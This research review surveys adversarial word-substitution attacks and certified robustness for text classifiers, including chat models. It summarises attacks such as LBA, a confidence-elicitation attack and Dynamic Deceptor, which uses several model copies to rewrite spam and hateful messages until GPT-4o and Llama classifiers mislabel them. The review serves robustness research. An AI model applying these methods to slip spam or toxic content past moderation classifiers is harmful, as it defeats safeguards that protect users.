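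They tested this on transformers with one to six layers and on the four-layer TinyBERT. With six layers, their method could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. But each test moved the vector of a single word within a small ball. Such a ball may contain no other word, so its size doesn't measure how many synonyms the model can handle. Liu and colleagues say the verification of transformers is at a very early stage.

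*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) helps explain why progress is slow. Finding the exact worst case for even one attention head is NP-hard when all the vectors can vary within boxes, so no efficient method is known. The exact worst case for one head can be computed efficiently if each word can only change to one of a list of alternatives, such as synonyms. But GPT-2 small, the model in Ataei's experiments, has 144 heads in 12 layers. From the second layer on, every vector can depend on several words, so the inputs no longer come from a short list. Ataei's certificates cover single heads and don't establish that a whole model's prediction will stay the same.

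Voting can be applied to models of any size, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input and calls this impractical for large models. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation for large language models by first having one shorten the text to its most important words. They then certify how many words can change in the shortened text. This doesn't guarantee robustness to the same number of changes in the original text, because changing one word there could affect which words the model keeps.

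### The guarantee is only as good as the list

Even a flawless proof covers only the substitutions on its list. With an empty list, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, and for a given model, adding words to the list can lower certified accuracy but never raise it. In the invented film review, suppose the list also offered "quiet" for "dull", a synonym in phrases like "a dull day's trading", with a score of 0.4. The worst total would rise from −1.1 to 0.4, and the review would lose its certificate even though every sensible substitution would still be safe.

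Training a model to be robust to the substitutions in such a list can also do harm, because the model has to ignore differences that should affect its answer. The lists that Jia and colleagues used come from counter-fitted embeddings, in which Chiang and Lee later found few true synonyms. Jia and colleagues relied on a survey by Alzantot and colleagues as evidence that the substitutions keep the label. But participants in that survey read reviews in which an attack had changed some of the words, while the certificate also covers reviews with every replaceable word changed at once.

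Jia and colleagues also considered treating each word and its neighbours as identical. Following the links from neighbour to neighbour put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier certified on every text along a chain of swaps from "good" to "bad" would have to give both ends the same label. So unless the lists of substitutes are filtered further, a useful classifier can't be certified on every text. Jia and colleagues did filter them when testing, using a language model to remove substitutes that fit the sentence badly.

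The same lists are also too short. Another 24,389 words, almost half the vocabulary, had no neighbours, so the certificate covers only attacks that leave them unchanged. It doesn't cover inserted words, deletions or rephrased sentences either. Huang and colleagues took substitutes from a paraphrase database instead and found both good and bad ones. Changing "rarely provides" to "rarely gives" in a film review sounds natural and fooled their classifier. Changing "fails loudly" to "fails aloud" also fooled it, but few people would write that.

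Bouri and Saoud object that real attackers don't have to keep to the defender's list. In their comparison of defences for BERT on IMDB, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler is 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% for undefended BERT. Ye and colleagues had certified an accuracy of 87.35% on the same dataset. The two results may come from different setups, but they are compatible, because SAFER's list requires a word similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler accepts much less similar words.

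## Do large language models change these findings?

Nearly all the results so far concern BERT and similar fine-tuned models. Developers can now also classify text by asking a large language model, for example, whether a review is positive or negative. Word swaps also fool the large models that researchers have tested, though the success rates still include texts whose meaning changed. Large models have made more difference to how researchers write altered texts, because they can suggest synonyms that suit the sentence. Researchers also use them to evaluate altered texts, and in one direct comparison the models' class labels came close to people's.

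### One attack on BERT and three chat models

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran the same attack on BERT and on three chat models, with the same limit on queries. Their attack, also called LBA, sees only predicted labels. It begins like the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, by swapping words at random and then restoring some of them. After that it keeps proposing new synonyms for the changed words, and scores each new version before spending a query on it:

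score = A × Q.

A is higher for positions where earlier changes in the attack often produced a wrong label. Q combines four automatic measures of quality. Half the weight is on changing fewer words, a quarter on USE similarity, and the rest on grammar and perplexity. The better a version scores compared with the current one, the more likely LBA is to send it to the target.

These are the results with 50 queries per MR sentence and 200 per Yelp review:

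| Target | Success on MR | Words changed on MR | Success on Yelp | Words changed on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna-7b | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

The two smaller chat models were about as easy to fool as BERT on single sentences, but all three chat models did clearly better on full reviews. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* suggests that BERT relies on surface clues in long documents, and chat models may do this less.

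The GPT-4o results are hard to interpret. The paper gives the model's full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, which belongs to a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model the attack fooled. LBA also changed a fifth or more of the words, which may have changed the correct class of some texts. Guo and colleagues checked for this only in the texts that fooled BERT, so some of the successes against GPT-4o may be texts that it classified correctly.

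Other successful attacks cause real classification mistakes, despite their odd wording. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks", and LLaMA2 changed its label from positive to negative. The rest of the review praises the food, the prices and the decor, so any reader would still call it positive.

### Asking a model how sure it is

An attacker who can't see a chat model's probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) did this with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Confidence Elicitation*. For each text, they asked the model for 20 guesses at the class, then for its confidence in those guesses, from "Lowest" to "Highest". They converted the confidence ratings to points from 1 to 5 and estimated each class's probability as roughly its share of the points.

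The attack selects up to five words at random and tries replacing each with its neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. It keeps a swap if the model's stated confidence in its current answer falls.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Best earlier label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| LLaMA-3, AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
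| Mistral, SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral, AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |

Asking the model how confident it was doubled the attack's success rate against LLaMA-3 on SST-2 but hardly helped against Mistral on the same dataset. Hiding the probabilities therefore protects a chat model less than it protects an ordinary classifier, though how much less depends on the model and the task.

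This attack's success rate of below 20% is low compared with TextFooler's against BERT, but the attack could change only five words, chose them at random, and needed only about 25 queries per success on SST-2. On AG News, the models also misclassified more than a third of the stories before any attack, whereas fine-tuned BERT misclassifies about 6%.

The check on meaning is no stricter than before. Formento and colleagues require an angular similarity of at least 0.84, which allows almost exactly the same angle between sentence vectors as TextFooler's default setting. In one of their examples, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and LLaMA-3's label changed from positive to negative. They consider the new sentence positive, but "refreshingly" expressed much of the praise, and a reader could reasonably be unsure what the new sentence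 means.

### Does a larger model resist better?

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of different sizes and attacked them with a gradient-based method that extends Meng and Wattenhofer's. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 58.1% |
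| T5 | 11 billion | 66.0% | 76.7% | 15.3% |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Larger T5 models resisted the attack much better than smaller ones on AG News, but no better on SST-2. Model family mattered more than size. The smallest OPT model, about the size of BERT, resisted the attack far better on IMDB and SST-2 than a T5 model almost 90 times as large.

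This result may reflect the attack as much as the models. On these three datasets, the attack changed 3% to 9% of the words for OPT and Llama, and 7% to 20% for T5. If gradients are a poor guide to useful swaps in OPT and Llama, the attack would fail on texts that a different search could alter to fool the models. Yang and colleagues used only one attack, so their results can't rule this out.

Small tests can also make a model look invulnerable. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that their attacks on RoBERTa had a 0% success rate, and describe its resilience as exceptional. They attacked only seven texts, because RoBERTa had already misclassified the other 13. Even if the true success rate were 34%, all seven attacks would fail about one time in twenty.

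Apart from the GPT-4o variant, the large models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. None of the experiments included the leading models of late 2026 or models that reason at length before answering. Newer models may well handle odd synonyms better.

### Letting a language model choose the synonyms

LLM-Attack, proposed in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, prompts a language model for synonyms of one word in a sentence. The prompt includes the whole sentence so that the model can suggest synonyms in the right sense. It instructs the model to keep the original meaning, syntax and grammar, and to list the synonyms that best preserve the sentence first.

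The rest of the attack is conventional. It ranks words by replacing each with an "unknown" marker, then tries up to 15 synonyms for each from the language model ChatGLM-Pro. It does not replace names or pronouns, and it rejects candidates that are too far from the original word in the word embeddings or that lower USE similarity below 0.9. It replaces only single words, so it is still a word-level attack.

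The researchers ran TextFooler and BAE under the same rules against BERT. Two people then judged the successful texts:

| Texts | Success on MR | Success on IMDB | Success on Yelp | Given correct class | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | – | 90.2% | – |
| TextFooler | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |

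People suspected LLM-Attack's texts far less often, and identified their class almost as reliably as they did for unaltered texts. The percentages in the last two columns are all consistent with 92 judgements per row, or 46 texts for each person. If so, people suspected LLM-Attack's texts 24 fewer times than BAE's. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but two people can't represent readers in general.

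Under the same rules, LLM-Attack fooled BERT less often than TextFooler did. One would expect this if TextFooler's extra successes come partly from bad synonyms. But LLM-Attack still succeeded on about half of the IMDB reviews, so better synonyms didn't make BERT look robust on long texts.

A language model that writes well also needs feedback from the model it is trying to fool. Formento and colleagues tested a method in which a model swaps words in a text to fool itself, without any search. The method succeeded on 2.2% of SST-2 sentences with LLaMA-3 and 3.6% with Mistral.

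### When models rewrite the whole text

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, give the language model much more freedom. Their attack, Dynamic Deceptor, splits the work among several copies of one model, each with its own prompt. To get a spam message past a classifier, it goes through these steps:

1. One copy explains why the message looks like spam.
2. Another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, such as avoiding phrases like "free offer".
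3. A third rewrites the message.
4. A fourth rates the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10.
5. If the target still answers correctly or the rating is too low, the first two copies revise the explanation and instructions, for up to eight rounds.

The attack targeted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified the texts from instructions alone. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 52% of spam text messages, 65% of false political statements, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive tweets. The attack needed only the predicted labels and cost about seven cents per text.

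These texts are no longer word-level adversarial examples, because the model can add, drop or reorder words. Even a small edit can change the number of words. One edit replaced "is responsible for" with "supported" in a false statement about a congressman and a federal loan guarantee. Larger rewrites can share hardly any words with the original, so these success rates aren't comparable with those of synonym attacks.

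The example also shows that greater freedom makes it easier to change the facts. The claim that someone supported a loan guarantee could be true even if the original claim, that they were responsible for it, is false. The problem is worse for hateful tweets. In one published example, the instructions are to remove any hateful or offensive language, and the rewrite replaces an insult with "this person", so a classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right.

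Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewrites were less aggressive than the originals and that some of the false statements gained invented details. The 97% is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-4o makes mistakes. The spam results are more convincing because a reworded advertisement can still serve the spammer's purpose. But the model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, which the spammer would have to fill in.

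It is still unclear whether people find such rewrites more natural than synonym swaps. Sultana and colleagues support their claim of naturalness with automatic tests. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of ordinary texts missed more than 95% of GPT-4o's rewrites, but text written by a language model is expected to have low perplexity. The human evidence comes from LLM-Attack, which changed only single words.

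### Language models as judges

Language models can also do the job of human raters at much lower cost. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave ChatGPT and three English teachers the same questions about AG News texts that had fooled BERT. They used 100 pairs of original and altered texts per attack, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| Texts | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT | Meaning preserved, teachers | Meaning preserved, ChatGPT |
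|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | 5.00 |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

All three attacks made the texts worse in both the teachers' and ChatGPT's ratings, and BAE's texts were the best of the three. But the drop was smaller in ChatGPT's ratings. The teachers rated BAE's texts 1.54 points less fluent than the originals, while ChatGPT rated them only 0.61 points less fluent. With a pass mark of 3.5, BAE's average text would pass on ChatGPT's ratings and fail on the teachers', so researchers can't simply reuse a threshold set with human ratings when a model does the rating.

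Both also rank BAE first for preserving meaning, although readers in two earlier surveys ranked it last or joint last. On AG News, BAE usually changes far fewer words than TextFooler, which helps when people rate whole texts. That can't explain the result of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who also had people compare whole texts. However, they used sentiment reviews, where a single antonym does more harm.

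A language model can catch some changes in meaning that a sentence encoder misses. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project a complete success with one calling it a complete failure. The sentence encoder USE gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. Llama-3-70B was less dependable and gave high scores to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message.

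### GPT-4o's verdict on LBA

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the texts that fooled BERT under the smallest query limits. They defined two scores:

- The consistency rate is the share of adversarial texts that GPT-4o assigns to their correct class.
- The fully understood rate is the share for which GPT-4o's response counts as "fully understood".

The consistency rate tests whether an alteration is label-preserving. Guo and colleagues treat the fully understood rate as a sign of coherence and fluency. LBA had the highest scores of the five label-only attacks they compared, but the second score was mostly low:

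| Dataset | Words changed | Correct class, unaltered | Consistency rate | Fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.0% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 14.3% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 8.2% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 4.2% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

On three of the datasets, GPT-4o's labels matched the dataset's nearly as often for altered texts as for the originals, so most of LBA's successes there seem to be real mistakes by BERT. On MR, the match rate fell by 25 percentage points. If GPT-4o classifies texts with reversed sentiment as accurately as it does the originals, about 30% of LBA's successes on MR had reversed the sentiment.

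The low scores for understanding probably have several causes. One is that many of the texts must be hard to follow. LBA changed about six of the 43 words in an average AG News story, and a few wrong words can obscure who did what while leaving the topic obvious. The score was highest on IMDB, where LBA changed the smallest share of words.

The standard is also strict, since a text that is mostly understandable to GPT-4o fails just as complete nonsense does. The paper doesn't give the wording of the question or the other possible answers. Passing doesn't show that a text is fluent either, since a clear text can still read oddly.

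The most serious gap is that Guo and colleagues don't report how many unaltered texts GPT-4o fully understood. AG News stories are clipped summaries full of names, and MR sentences appear without the rest of the review, so GPT-4o might not fully understand some of the originals either. On AG News, the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues changed 39.3% of the words, and GPT-4o fully understood 9.7% of the resulting texts. LBA changed little more than a third as many words, but the share fully understood was only six percentage points higher. Either a few bad substitutions are enough to make a story hard to understand, or GPT-4o would also fail to fully understand many of the originals.

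### Do people agree with GPT-4o?

Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of altered texts, using 50 originals from each of two datasets. These are the shares of correct labels:

| Attack | GPT-4o, MR | People, MR | GPT-4o, IMDB | People, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
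| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The two sets of figures differ by at most about four points, and in both, the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues is much worse than the others on IMDB. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can estimate how often an attack preserves the class.

The comparison between GPT-4o and the volunteers is weaker evidence about individual texts. The volunteers read texts from attacks with a larger query limit, so they and GPT-4o didn't judge the same examples. Two judges can also reach the same average while disagreeing about which texts kept their sentiment. With only 50 originals per dataset, LBA's three-point lead over LeapAttack on MR could easily be due to chance.

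The volunteers labelled only sentiment, so no human ratings support the fully understood rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, found that automated judges of harmful answers often did little better than chance under adversarial conditions, although earlier work had reported high agreement between such judges and people.
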